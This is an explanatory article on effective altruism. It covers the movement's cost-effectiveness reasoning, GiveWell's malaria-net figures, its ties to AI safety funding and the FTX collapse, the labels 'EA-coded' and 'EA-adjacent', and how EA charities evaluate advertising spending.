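# Effective altruism's reputation in the AI world and whether it helps or harms AI safety

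## What effective altruism is and how it became linked to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, then put money or working time into them. It took shape around 2010, with a focus largely on charities that fight disease in poor countries. Some of its members were also early to work on AI safety, the research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. EA donors supplied much of the field's early funding, and many of its researchers came to it through EA. As a result, EA's reputation affects how people see AI safety, and people who work on AI disagree about whether this helps or harms the field.

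### The working ideas

EA starts from impartiality, the idea that a person's welfare counts the same wherever she lives and whether or not the donor will ever meet her. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for this in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality." He argued that someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child has just as much reason to save a child dying thousands of miles away. Many effective altruists extend the same concern to farm animals. Those who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, extend it to people who do not exist yet.

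EA organisations compare causes with one another, whereas most charities take their cause as given and try to serve it well. A "cause area" in EA is a broad problem, such as malaria, factory farming or AI risk, that competes with others for funding. Within a cause area, EA organisations rank projects by cost-effectiveness, the amount of a chosen result that each unit of money or time produces. Ken Berger and Robert Penna of the rating service Charity Navigator said it was elitist to weigh beneficiaries against one another in this way. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that such comparisons are hard and sometimes impossible, but often necessary.

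Effective altruists treat careers in the same way. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity named after the rough number of hours in a working life, advises people to choose work by its expected good, which is the benefit if the plan succeeds multiplied by the chance that it does. By this measure, some people should do research or go into government, and others should take a well-paid job and donate much of the salary, which effective altruists call "earning to give". Expected good also favours some long shots, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can outrank a modest benefit that is nearly certain. The case for working on AI depends on this reasoning far more than the case for fighting malaria does.

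### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes the calculations that most people associate with EA. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the largest grant it has made, $276 million for insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The money will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as extra, because the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets itself. The Global Fund's money will now go on delivery. The grant therefore spends $6 per extra net. GiveWell expects it to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100 spent and nearly 700 extra nets.

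Saving one life takes many nets because nearly everyone who sleeps under them would have lived anyway. GiveWell (2021) laid out the steps for an earlier grant in Guinea, where $4,500 paid for 1,001 nets at under $5 each. Families use about 79 percent of such nets, which leaves 795. Each covers 1.8 people on average, so 1,431 people sleep under them. Around 12 of those people would die in a normal year from any cause, and academic studies suggest that the nets prevent about 0.6 of those deaths. The protection lasts 2.1 years, for a total of 1.3 deaths averted. GiveWell then cut this to 1.0 because its own spending leads other funders to move some of their money elsewhere, so the estimated cost per death averted is $4,500.

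Comparing nets with a programme that raises incomes, for example, requires a common unit and moral judgments that no trial can supply. In GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), one unit is the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year. Averting the death of a child under five from malaria counts for 116 units, and averting the death of someone older counts for 73. GiveWell scores each programme against a benchmark, which in that analysis was giving people cash with no conditions. The Congo grant scores about 16 times the current benchmark, and GiveWell's bar for funding is 6 times. Its analysts see a 25% chance that the grant's true score is below 5.4 and a 25% chance that it is above 20.8, so the grant could plausibly fall below the bar.

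The estimates have changed over the years. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 per life for the nets it funded from 2022 to 2024, and the 2023 analysis had a range of $3,000 to $8,000 depending on the place, so "a few thousand dollars" is a safer summary than any single figure. For the Congo grant, GiveWell also checked an old prediction, which it had rarely done before. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, a recent national survey showed that past net campaigns had reduced malaria infections by close to the amount its staff had forecast.

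### From charity to AI risk

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to the charities they judge most effective. In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours decided to set up a joint parent body and chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism by vote. The wider movement took its name from the centre, which registered as a charity in 2012.

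Meanwhile, another group had been thinking about AI. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) studied how to make advanced AI safe. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to human survival. Many of their supporters met on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well and the home of what became known as the rationalist community. Rationalists and charity evaluators both liked explicit probabilities and were willing to accept odd-sounding conclusions if the argument led there. They also shared some donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. When the Centre for Effective Altruism rebuilt its discussion forum in 2018, it used LessWrong's code. Still, plenty of people belonged to one community and had little interest in the other.

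The argument that carried AI risk into EA used the movement's standard method for comparing causes, which goes by the names importance, tractability and neglectedness. One common way to write it is as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel, so multiplying the three factors gives cost-effectiveness, and people can estimate each factor separately. The case for importance is that if advanced AI could kill everyone, solving even a small part of the problem is worth a great deal. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million raises the resources of a $10 million field by 10 percent, but those of a $1 billion field by only 0.1 percent. When EA was forming, very few people worked on AI safety, so each new researcher or donor made a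 large proportional difference. Tractability was always the weakest part of the case, and supporters argued only that the chance of progress was well above zero.

Some arithmetic helps explain why this persuaded people. Suppose a project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, as many as about $33 million of malaria nets would save at the Congo grant's rate. Longtermists would value the project far more, since extinction would also prevent every later generation. But nobody can test ways to prevent extinction in a randomised trial, so the one-in-a-million figure is somebody's judgment. If the true figure is a thousandth of that, $33 million of nets would save far more people alive today than the project would. An effective altruist who distrusts such guesses can accept the movement's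 basic outlook and still give only to malaria charities, and many do roughly that.

The turn to AI put some members off. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told the news agency AFP that he found it "a little bit off-putting" at first but had been "totally wrong" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). Others changed careers because of it. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, believing both that AI could do enormous good and that it might destroy humanity. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, took the Giving What We Can pledge early on but now keeps his distance from the movement.

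### The collapse of FTX

By 2022 the most famous effective altruist was probably Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had briefly been director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 before leaving to start a trading firm, Alameda Research. He presented himself as earning to give, which meant making as many billions as he could and donating them. The FTX Foundation, which he launched in February 2021, became a major funder of some EA organisations.

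In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy. The foundation shut down the same month. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud over his use of customers' money. EA organisations had lost a large donor, and the person many outsiders knew them by turned out to be a criminal. Critics linked his fondness for expected-value reasoning to his gambling with other people's savings. Defenders answered that fraud violates the honesty the movement asks of its members, and that MacAskill had already defined EA as doing the most good "without violating constraints". According to eNCA, the movement had grown steadily until FTX collapsed, then went through several difficult years.

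### The movement today

EA has no leader, official spokesperson or membership list. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and supports local groups without directing them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that he likes it this way, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a spokesperson became more awkward in the autumn of 2026, when US officials began to attack the movement by name.

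Effective altruism has no membership list, so the best picture of who belongs comes from the EA Survey, which the research group Rethink Priorities runs. The 2024 survey drew 2,078 responses, about 40 percent fewer than in 2022. Men made up 68.8 percent of respondents and women 26.3 percent, and 75 percent of respondents were white. The average age was 32.4, and the median had risen from 25 in 2014 to 31. Around 70 percent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 percent on the right. Of those who named a university, about 30 percent had attended one of the world's top 25. A quarter were vegan. Research was the most common career strategy, at 18.5 percent, and earning to give had recovered to 15 percent from 10.2 percent two years earlier. The people who chose to answer are probably the keener members, and nobody knows how closely they match the rest. Nolan and Forlini observe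 that this profile makes the movement easy to caricature as elitist and out of touch.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, concedes that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but he told AFP that global health has received "much more money than AI" for many years. The available totals broadly support him. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that organisations working on EA-style principles moved about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly half went to global health and about 30 percent to reducing global catastrophic risks, up from 20 percent the year before. The second category also includes pandemics, so AI's share is smaller than 30 percent.

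The catastrophic-risk money comes overwhelmingly from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It directed about $1 billion that year, with around half going to catastrophic risks and 35 percent to global health, the reverse of the overall pattern. By Moore's figures, all other donors combined gave only about 10 percent of their money to catastrophic risks. Several funders did not report, including some that are active in AI safety, so the true share may be higher. The totals also depend on who counts as an EA funder. *historical ea funding data 2025 update* withdrew an initial conclusion that EA grants had been falling since 2022, after adding funders that the first count had missed.

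Coefficient Giving has since shifted heavily towards global health. In July 2026, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion and described the increase as a one-off surge. Four months later, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced further funding that brought the total to $4.5 billion over three years, including $2 billion to expand malaria work. Some of the money for malaria nets may eventually come from AI. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports a pledge of future shares from those investments to the net charity. Moore expects that many of the people now becoming wealthy, including Dario Amodei, will consider giving on EA principles,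 though how much they will give, and when, is still uncertain.

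## What people mean by "EA-coded"

"EA-coded" is an informal term for someone or something that looks or sounds like effective altruism, whether or not there is any real connection. Anyone who wants to know whether a person or company belongs to EA has to go by such signs. The term has no settled definition, and people who use it rarely say which signs they mean.

### Where "-coded" comes from

Social scientists began using "coded" in a similar way in the late 1960s and early 1970s, mainly about race, gender and sexuality, according to a linguist interviewed by Yahoo Entertainment. Dictionary.com uses *queer-coded* for a fictional character whose creators imply through subtext or stereotypes that the character is LGBT+ but never confirm it. Online fans later used the word more loosely, and by 2024 they were calling the singer Sabrina Carpenter "Barbie coded" for her blond hair and her outfits.

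Calling something "coded" leaves open whether the resemblance goes deeper than appearance. In *-coded*, Zimmer (2026) answered a member of a linguists' mailing list who had wondered whether the suffix simply means "-appearing". The example they were discussing came from someone who described living "a very conservative-coded life despite being liberal", with a retired combat veteran for a husband and a move to rural Missouri to start a small farm. The description isn't contradictory, because "coded" refers to how the life looks from outside.

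Some older uses of "coded" also imply a hidden message. *-coded* (2026), from the same discussion, reprints an account of newspaper companionship ads that were "obviously gay-coded" to readers who knew the signals, though even alert editors sometimes missed them. The people who placed the ads deliberately chose words that some readers would understand and others would miss. An EA-coded person may not be sending any hidden message, but the word can still suggest concealment, which helps anyone who wants to use it as an accusation.

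The term "EA-coded" also means something only to readers who already know what EA looks like. Marissa Fond, a linguist at Georgetown University, told Yahoo Entertainment that a reader who understands this kind of phrase joins the writer in a small in-group.

### How people use the phrase

The clearest uses of the exact phrase are about AI models. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, reports how seven language models, in ten configurations, answered when asked in May 2026 where they would give money away and which jobs are morally best. The author called many of the answers "highly EA-coded" without defining the term, but scored them on a closely related measure, "EA-explicitness". An answer scored 3 if it endorsed EA by name as the right framework, 2 if it took doing the most good as the aim without naming EA, 1 if it cited an EA-associated framework or organisation such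 as GiveWell, and 0 otherwise.

On the money question, two answers scored 3, three scored 2, two scored 1 and three scored 0. The author still described the conclusions of the three that scored 0 as "relatively EA-coded", since all three ranked effective global health charities first or second. In this usage, an answer can be EA-coded because of its conclusions, even if it uses none of the movement's vocabulary. Answers to the jobs question were more EA-coded, with every answer scoring at least 1 and seven of the ten putting work on catastrophic AI risk first or second.

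These results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. The author's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked three chatbots about giving money away in her own words, and their answers scored 2, 1 and 0. A commenter tried a message from a parent who had just taken a son to hospital and wanted to do more for other families, and Gemini's replies contained nothing resembling EA. The same commenter gave a mundane explanation for the original results, which I think is plausible. Few people write about giving without a particular cause in mind, and a large share of those who do are close to EA, so the models may be repeating the most common answer. Another commenter, writing as a member of the movement, called Claude's answers more "us-coded" than expected.

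Reporters and critics tend to describe people, companies and policies with close equivalents of "EA-coded". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, calls Open Philanthropy "EA-linked". Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, applies "EA-affiliated" collectively to researchers, politicians and industry leaders. Torres (2026), in the hostile account *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attributes the regulatory agenda of Humans First, an advocacy group that appeals to conservatives, to "the EA ecosystem".

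A writer who calls something "EA-linked" or "EA-affiliated" is claiming a tie that somebody could check, and ought to be able to name the grant or job behind it. "EA-coded" is a weaker claim, which only requires the writer to point to a resemblance.

### The signs people go by

People usually notice the vocabulary first. Effective altruists talk about expected value, "impact" and neglectedness, and those who work on AI often give a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) satirises this with imaginary "Drone Safety Researchers", who think superintelligent dogs will probably sprout thumbs and fly drones into people. The picture at the top is captioned "it's actually just basic bayesian inference". The joke depends on readers associating talk of probabilities with a particular crowd.

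Funding is easier to trace, because large funders publish their grants. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the partisan campaign group Bull Moose Project, starts with Coefficient Giving and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and describes AI safety organisations as front groups for their funders. Its list includes both the Center for AI Safety and the Tides Foundation, a general progressive grantmaker with no particular connection to EA. Funding alone is too broad a sign that an organisation is EA. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and few people would call OpenAI an EA company on that basis.

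Critics also infer EA sympathies from personal ties. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked into his associates. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt but argues that he already belonged to an organised "doomer" and EA network before he joined the AI labs. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that, of two Anthropic staff who played down the company's connection with EA, one is married to Holden Karnofsky and the other used to be married to William MacAskill. A marriage is good evidence that someone has met effective altruists and knows their views, but much weaker evidence that she shares them.

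People also associate effective altruism with particular causes. In *Effective Altruism*, ozymandias (2025) observes that people usually identify the movement by three groups with little obvious in common: those who fund well-tested health programmes for the global poor, those who campaign for farmed animals and worry about insects, and those who fear that AI will kill everyone. Shrimp welfare has become the stock example of these causes, and a White House memo reported by eNCA accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". Concern for digital minds, AI systems that may have morally important experiences, has a similar effect on people hearing of it for the first time.

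The last sign is a person's manner, especially a readiness to work through moral questions aloud with arithmetic. Nolan and Forlini describe the founders' idea as treating charity and ethics "like a math problem". Effective altruists know how this comes across. *Every anti-EA thinkpiece*, a parody of press coverage posted on their own forum, shows them comparing one person's enjoyment of Picasso with another's enjoyment of a sandwich.

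How strongly a trait suggests that someone is an effective altruist depends on how common it is among everyone else. In an invented example, 10 of the 100 people in an AI company's office are effective altruists, and 8 of those 10 talk in probabilities. If 30 of the other 90 do too, someone who talks that way has about a 21 percent chance (8 in 38) of being an effective altruist. If 3 of the 10 donate to shrimp welfare and only 1 of the other 90 does, a shrimp welfare donor has a 75 percent chance (3 in 4). The setting matters for the same reason, so talking in probabilities is weaker evidence in an office full of statisticians than in a town council.

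### Four claims in one phrase

"EA-coded" can mean that someone holds EA ideas, belongs to the EA community, takes EA money, or merely sounds like EA. The term conflates these four claims, which need different evidence.

It is harder than it looks to check whether someone holds EA's ideas. *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* argues that EA is the question of how to do the most good, whereas feminism and secularism are answers to questions. If so, two people can both be doing EA and agree on almost no conclusions. Belonging to the community depends on whose conferences and group houses a person turns up at. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told AFP at the October 2026 EA Global conference in New York that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", so he would presumably put ideas ahead of belonging. Financial ties to EA are a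 matter of record. Something can sound like EA without having any connection to it, as the language models show.

The claims overlap in practice, since people who take EA grants are more likely than average to hold EA ideas, and those who hold the ideas often make friends in the community. A critic goes wrong by proving the easiest claim and then asserting the hardest. A grant record can show that an AI safety group took Coefficient Giving's money, but not that the group's staff share Coefficient Giving's goals, and still less that everyone who backs the same policy does. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, merges the categories differently, by calling the whole rationalist community "the EA formation". That may fairly describe a social scene, but it includes many rationalists who never took much interest in EA.

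Joan, a hypothetical policy analyst at a Washington think tank, drafts rules for reporting AI accidents. Coefficient Giving pays half her salary. She trained as an insurance actuary, so she talks about expected losses and, if asked, says she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. She has never been to an EA event. She gives to her church and the local food bank, and she thinks people owe more to their neighbours than to strangers, which directly contradicts EA's starting point.

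| Who is judging Joan | What they go by | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign researcher who tracks donors | The grant | Part of the EA network |
| A reporter on a deadline | The grant and her subject | "EA-linked" |
| A colleague who hears her in meetings | The 5 percent and the expected losses | EA-coded |
| A regular at EA Global | Her beliefs, and that nobody there knows her | Not an effective altruist |
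| Her pastor | Her giving | Generous, and good with numbers |

Every row is based on something true about Joan, and the reporter's wording is defensible, but the campaign researcher mistakes a source of income for a set of beliefs. Joan would also have trouble correcting this, because any denial would sound like those given by people with closer ties to EA.

### Why the same sign reads as rigour or as coldness

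Many donors and scientists see open calculation as a sign of seriousness. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists understand and justify what they do. To this audience, ranking and measurement are signs that the giver has checked whether the money works and will change course if it doesn't. Stating a probability helps in the same way, because other people can dispute it and compare it with what happens later.

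Other audiences take the calculation as a sign of the speaker's character. GiveWell, for example, gives heavier weight to a young child's death. Anyone who divides a health budget between programmes makes this kind of judgment, usually without saying so, and a programme officer may be grateful to see it written down. But someone who has just lost a parent may hear only that a stranger has given that death a lower weight. People expect friends and relatives to refuse some comparisons, and a person who makes them readily seems capable of making them about anyone.

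The charge of arrogance is separate and concerns who chooses the numbers. eNCA notes that critics have often accused wealthy EA donors of self-importance and believing they alone know how best to give. A warm donor could still deserve that criticism if the people affected had no say.

In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes hearing Singer's drowning-child argument for the first time, from Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism. Levov was working on a farm and had just struggled through a class on Hegel, and he found the argument insultingly simple. He wanted to know why he should give money to someone far away he had no connection to. Afterwards he and his friends walked around the garden attacking effective altruism, and one of them held up a ripe tomato as proof that the world is mysterious. They objected to the idea that anyone could have the right to administer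 pleasure and pain, life and death, to other people, and they don't seem to have thought Robinson had his facts wrong.

The argument kept bothering Levov, and in October 2025 he went to EA Global in New York. His account of the conference begins in a quiet hotel hallway, where a young English volunteer writes his name in cursive on an index card. Another volunteer hands him a pale grey shirt with Victorian-style drawings of birds and three statements: the world is awful, it is better than it once was, and it can still be much better. The scene is very different from the "wacky cult" described by the New York Post, but holding those three claims in mind at once is EA-coded in its own way. Sympathetic outsiders can find the outlook strange too. The scientist Michael Nielsen wrote long notes on EA partly to work out what he liked about it and why he found the mindset "so foreign".

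### "EA-adjacent"

People who share EA ideas or have EA friends but decline the label often call themselves "EA-adjacent", which lets them acknowledge a connection without saying how strong it is. People usually choose this description for themselves, whereas outsiders decide who is "EA-coded".

One explanation for why people call themselves "EA-adjacent" is fear after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some people who had happily called themselves effective altruists switched to "EA-adjacent" while doing the same work with the same colleagues. A link to the movement had become embarrassing, and they worried about losing jobs or allies over it. This probably accounts for much of the later growth in the habit, but not for the term itself, because Nielsen (2022) was already addressing "EA-adjacent people" in June of that year. Some people doing EA work had also long avoided calling themselves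 effective altruists on principle, because they thought of EA as a question and didn't think a question should be an identity.

Another explanation is that people want to seem unbiased. A party member who forecasts a win for her own party is less likely to be believed than a pollster who makes the same forecast. Likewise, an AI researcher who warns of catastrophe may expect a fairer hearing as an independent scientist than as a member of a movement known for such warnings. This motive is respectable up to a point, but if the researcher came to the subject through EA, listeners might reasonably want to know that.

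Disagreement is another reason people may avoid the EA label. EA includes people who think nobody should be trying to build human-level AI yet, and people who have taken jobs at Anthropic to build it carefully. Either group may feel that the label commits them to the other's position. Some members left over how EA leaders dealt with FTX, and others dislike the movement's politics or its distance from public campaigning, so "adjacent" describes them accurately.

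The explanations imply different behavior. Someone who objects to particular ideas should be able to name them. Someone who wants to look impartial should avoid other labels too, and someone who is afraid should be franker in private than on the record. Many people probably have several of these motives and could not say which matters most. A listener will learn more by asking which parts of EA the person accepts than by asking whether they are "an EA".

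## How effectiveness thinking shapes advertising spending

An organisation that takes effective altruism seriously sets its advertising budget much as GiveWell chooses grants. It picks a result, estimates the cost per unit, and spends until the next dollar would do more good somewhere else. Commercial advertisers do something similar with profit as the goal. But a shoe shop can find out within weeks whether an ad sold shoes, while a charity that wants people to change career may wait years to learn whether anyone did, and then has to decide what the change was worth.

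### From an outcome to a budget

The organisation starts by choosing an outcome. Clicks and newsletter sign-ups are easy to count, but they are only a means to the real aim, which might be people moving into more useful careers or money reaching a good charity. Most organisations count an early step, such as subscriptions, and guess how many subscribers will go on to do what the organisation wants.

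The cost per outcome depends on how many outcomes the ads caused. Suppose a careers charity spends $100,000 on a campaign, including staff time, and 100 people who first heard of it through the ads later change career. That is $1,000 per career change if the ads caused all of them. If half of those people would have found the charity anyway, through a friend or a web search, the ads caused only 50 changes, at $2,000 each. GiveWell made the same kind of correction when it counted only about half of the nets in its Congo grant as extra.

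The charity then compares the ads with its other options. For this it needs the cost of the next career change, which is usually higher than the average so far because the most interested people tend to respond first. Suppose a second $100,000 causes 20 changes and a third causes 8. If the charity values each change at $10,000, it should not have spent the third $100,000, because those changes cost $12,500 each, even though the average over the whole $300,000 is about $3,850. If one-to-one advice calls can produce a career change for $4,000, the second $100,000 was also a mistake, because those changes cost $5,000 each.

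### 80,000 Hours buys an audience

80,000 Hours has published more about its advertising than most EA organisations. Its head of marketing, Bella Forristal, described its first big marketing push in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (2023). The charity spent about $120,000 on marketing in 2021 and $2.65 million in 2022. The 2022 spending included $1.04 million on free books for people who joined its newsletter, $910,000 on sponsored placements with content creators such as YouTubers, and $338,000 on digital ads.

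About 167,000 people subscribed that year, up from 30,000 the year before, at a cost of roughly $16 each. If spending $120,000 would have brought in 30,000 of them anyway, each additional subscriber cost roughly $18. The newsletter list grew by only about 108,000.

Forristal said subscribers were a stand-in for career changes, which happen on average about two years after someone first hears of 80,000 Hours. Her best early evidence came from a small set of social media ads in 2017. Eighteen months later, 70 people who had found the charity through those ads reported some change to their career plans, and at least one had moved into a job the charity was especially excited about. She also expected the new audience to be less interested on average, and her team's measurements confirmed it. The team accounted for this and still thought the spending looked good.

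She also listed several possible harms that cost per subscriber doesn't measure. The EA community might grow too fast, and people might get sick of the ads. Some might hear a mediocre version of the ideas and dismiss them for good, when a better version would have persuaded them later. Many of the cheapest sign-ups came through heavily male audiences, such as science and engineering channels on YouTube, so chasing sign-ups could make the movement even more uniform.

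80,000 Hours increased its marketing spending about 22-fold in 2022, while the hours people spent on its website rose by 38 percent. It attributed the weak response partly to the lower interest of people who arrive through marketing, and partly to older articles losing readers. The hours also excluded time spent reading its free books.

According to the *80,000 Hours review* (2025), the charity had spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, with results that generally met or beat expectations. An internal analysis then found that the ads were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. 80,000 Hours decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into its own videos. It kept its book giveaway, since the analysis's findings did not count against it.

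This example reflects fairly well on the method. A team that looked only at subscribers would have carried on, since the list had passed 560,000 by the end of 2024. But the analysis took a long time because the outcome is slow to appear, and outsiders can't check the analysis.

The cut was partly reversed by May 2026, when 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advert for a marketing job, gave a yearly budget of around $2 million and a plan to "scale quickly over the next few years". The advert gives no reason for the increase, though the work included a new book. It asks applicants to check whether the results that ad platforms report match what people go on to do, the problem the 2025 analysis had exposed.

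### Free clicks and small trials

Few EA organisations have millions to spend on marketing, and many have passed up free advertising. Google gives registered charities $10,000 a month in search ad credits. Winchell (2021), in *Digital marketing is under-utilized in EA*, looked at about ten EA charities and found that only one used the whole grant. Charities can't spend the credits on bed nets, so they only have to decide whether the visitors the ads bring are worth the staff time.

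Winchell, who worked at Google helping large advertisers, also calculated a break-even point for paid ads. Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity, had an average pledge of about $2 million. Display ads cost about $2 per thousand showings, so a billion showings would cost $2 million, which one extra pledge of average size would cover. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison equates a promised dollar with a dollar in hand. Some founders will never pay, and others would have given the money away anyway.

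Commenters on Winchell's post disagreed widely about how much a new member is worth. One suggested paying perhaps $1 billion to double the movement from 3,000 to 6,000 people, or about $333,000 per new member. Another thought $33,333 or $3,333 sounded better. The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest, so whether almost any campaign looks worth its cost depends on which figure is used.

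Trials can at least settle smaller questions. The economist David Reinstein introduced EA Market Testing in September 2021. The EA Forum's *Marketing* page lists the trials that followed at Giving What We Can, which covered its pledge page and the messages it used to promote a giving guide. If a charity shows two versions of a page to visitors at random, any reliable difference in sign-ups comes from the page. Ads are harder to compare, because the platform chooses who sees each one and may show them to different sorts of people. Neither kind of trial shows whether the people who signed up will give more over their lives, which is what the charity wants to know. The *Marketing* page also lists a cost-effectiveness analysis of about $1,260 worth of social media ads, so effective altruists evidently analyze even very small amounts of spending.

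### What a minute of attention costs

AI safety groups have a harder version of the problem, since they often want people to understand a risk, and understanding has no obvious unit. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed one for YouTube videos:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

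The first three terms give the total minutes watched. Audience quality is 1 for a random person and higher for people with more influence, money or talent. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys its message and how much that message matters, with the average video by the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles set at 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants people to hear. Dividing the total by the cost gives a figure per dollar.

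Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar. A 30-second ad at the 2025 Super Bowl would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, or about 8 minutes per dollar. That rises to 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as the average person.

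The weights matter a great deal. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos cost about $1 million over ten years and drew about 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar. An audience weight of 12 raises that to roughly 380 weighted minutes per dollar. Miles got the high weight partly because Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. About 46 of the 50 were people he met around a San Francisco workspace called Mox and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. He accepted that this biased the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety, but he cares more about reaching people like them.

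Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and TikTok clips, disputed even the raw data, saying the viewing figure for his clips was too low by a factor of ten. Using his own count of minutes and Abramovitch's cost estimate, he calculated 160 minutes per dollar, not the published 18. They also disagreed about whether to count his unpaid weeks as a cost. Abramovitch said they should count, since otherwise a creator could look efficient simply by not drawing a salary, and he seems right. Abramovitch had also given Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality weight of 0.2, while Trazzi thought it deserved 2.7.

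Abramovitch and Chen noted that they had measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. This distinction is easy to overlook. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, for example, pitches a paid programme for twenty new creators on the grounds that each dollar yields about 120 viewer-minutes. Beginners may well do worse than the established channels in the original sample, if only because nobody collects data on channels that never found an audience.

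80,000 Hours ran into the same difficulty with its own videos. Chana Messinger (2025), who ran the programme, reports in a retrospective that the first video, about the *AI 2027* scenario, cost about $160,000 and was watched for 1.4 million hours, or 11 cents an hour. The second cost about $174,000, or 39 cents an hour. Messinger thought an hour of video could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. The equivalent of one reading hour therefore cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video, and up to $117 for the second. She thought even the pessimistic end compared well with other programmes. But when a commenter asked what the videos were meant to achieve, she agreed that her team had not yet settled on a final measure and so didn't know how much impact it was having.

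### Two campaigns and a missing 40 cents

A hypothetical example shows the problem with unmeasured effects. A charity runs two campaigns, A and B, which cost $100,000 each. A causes 50 career changes and B causes 10, and the charity values each change at $10,000.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Career changes | 50 | 10 |
| Cost per change | $2,000 | $10,000 |
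| Measured value | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Other people reached | Very few | One million |

On the measured results, campaign A is five times better than campaign B, which only just earns back its cost. But B also showed the charity's name to a million people. The measured gap between them is $400,000, so B matches A if its unmeasured effect is worth 40 cents per person reached.

Forty cents per person reached is easier to judge when converted into career changes. At $10,000 per change, $400,000 is equivalent to 40 changes, or one for every 25,000 people reached. It is quite believable that one viewer in 25,000 would remember the name three years later, when bored at work, and look it up. But this effect would be almost impossible to detect, because a survey of 2,000 people who saw the campaign would most likely include no such person.

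A's lead is also less certain if the charity hasn't properly discounted for people who would have come anyway. If A mostly reached people who were already searching for career advice, perhaps only 20 of the 50 changes were due to the ads. A's value then falls to $200,000, and B needs only 10 cents of value per person to match it.

Professional marketers think EA organisations make this sort of mistake all the time. James Odene estimates in User-Friendly's *A short post on long-term marketing* (2023) that about 5 percent of a typical target audience is ready to act now. Ads that ask for a sign-up or a donation work on those people but have little effect on the other 95 percent, who have to hear of an organisation long before they need it. Odene recommends spending about 60 percent of a budget on becoming known and 40 percent on prompting action, a split he takes from research on commercial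 campaigns.

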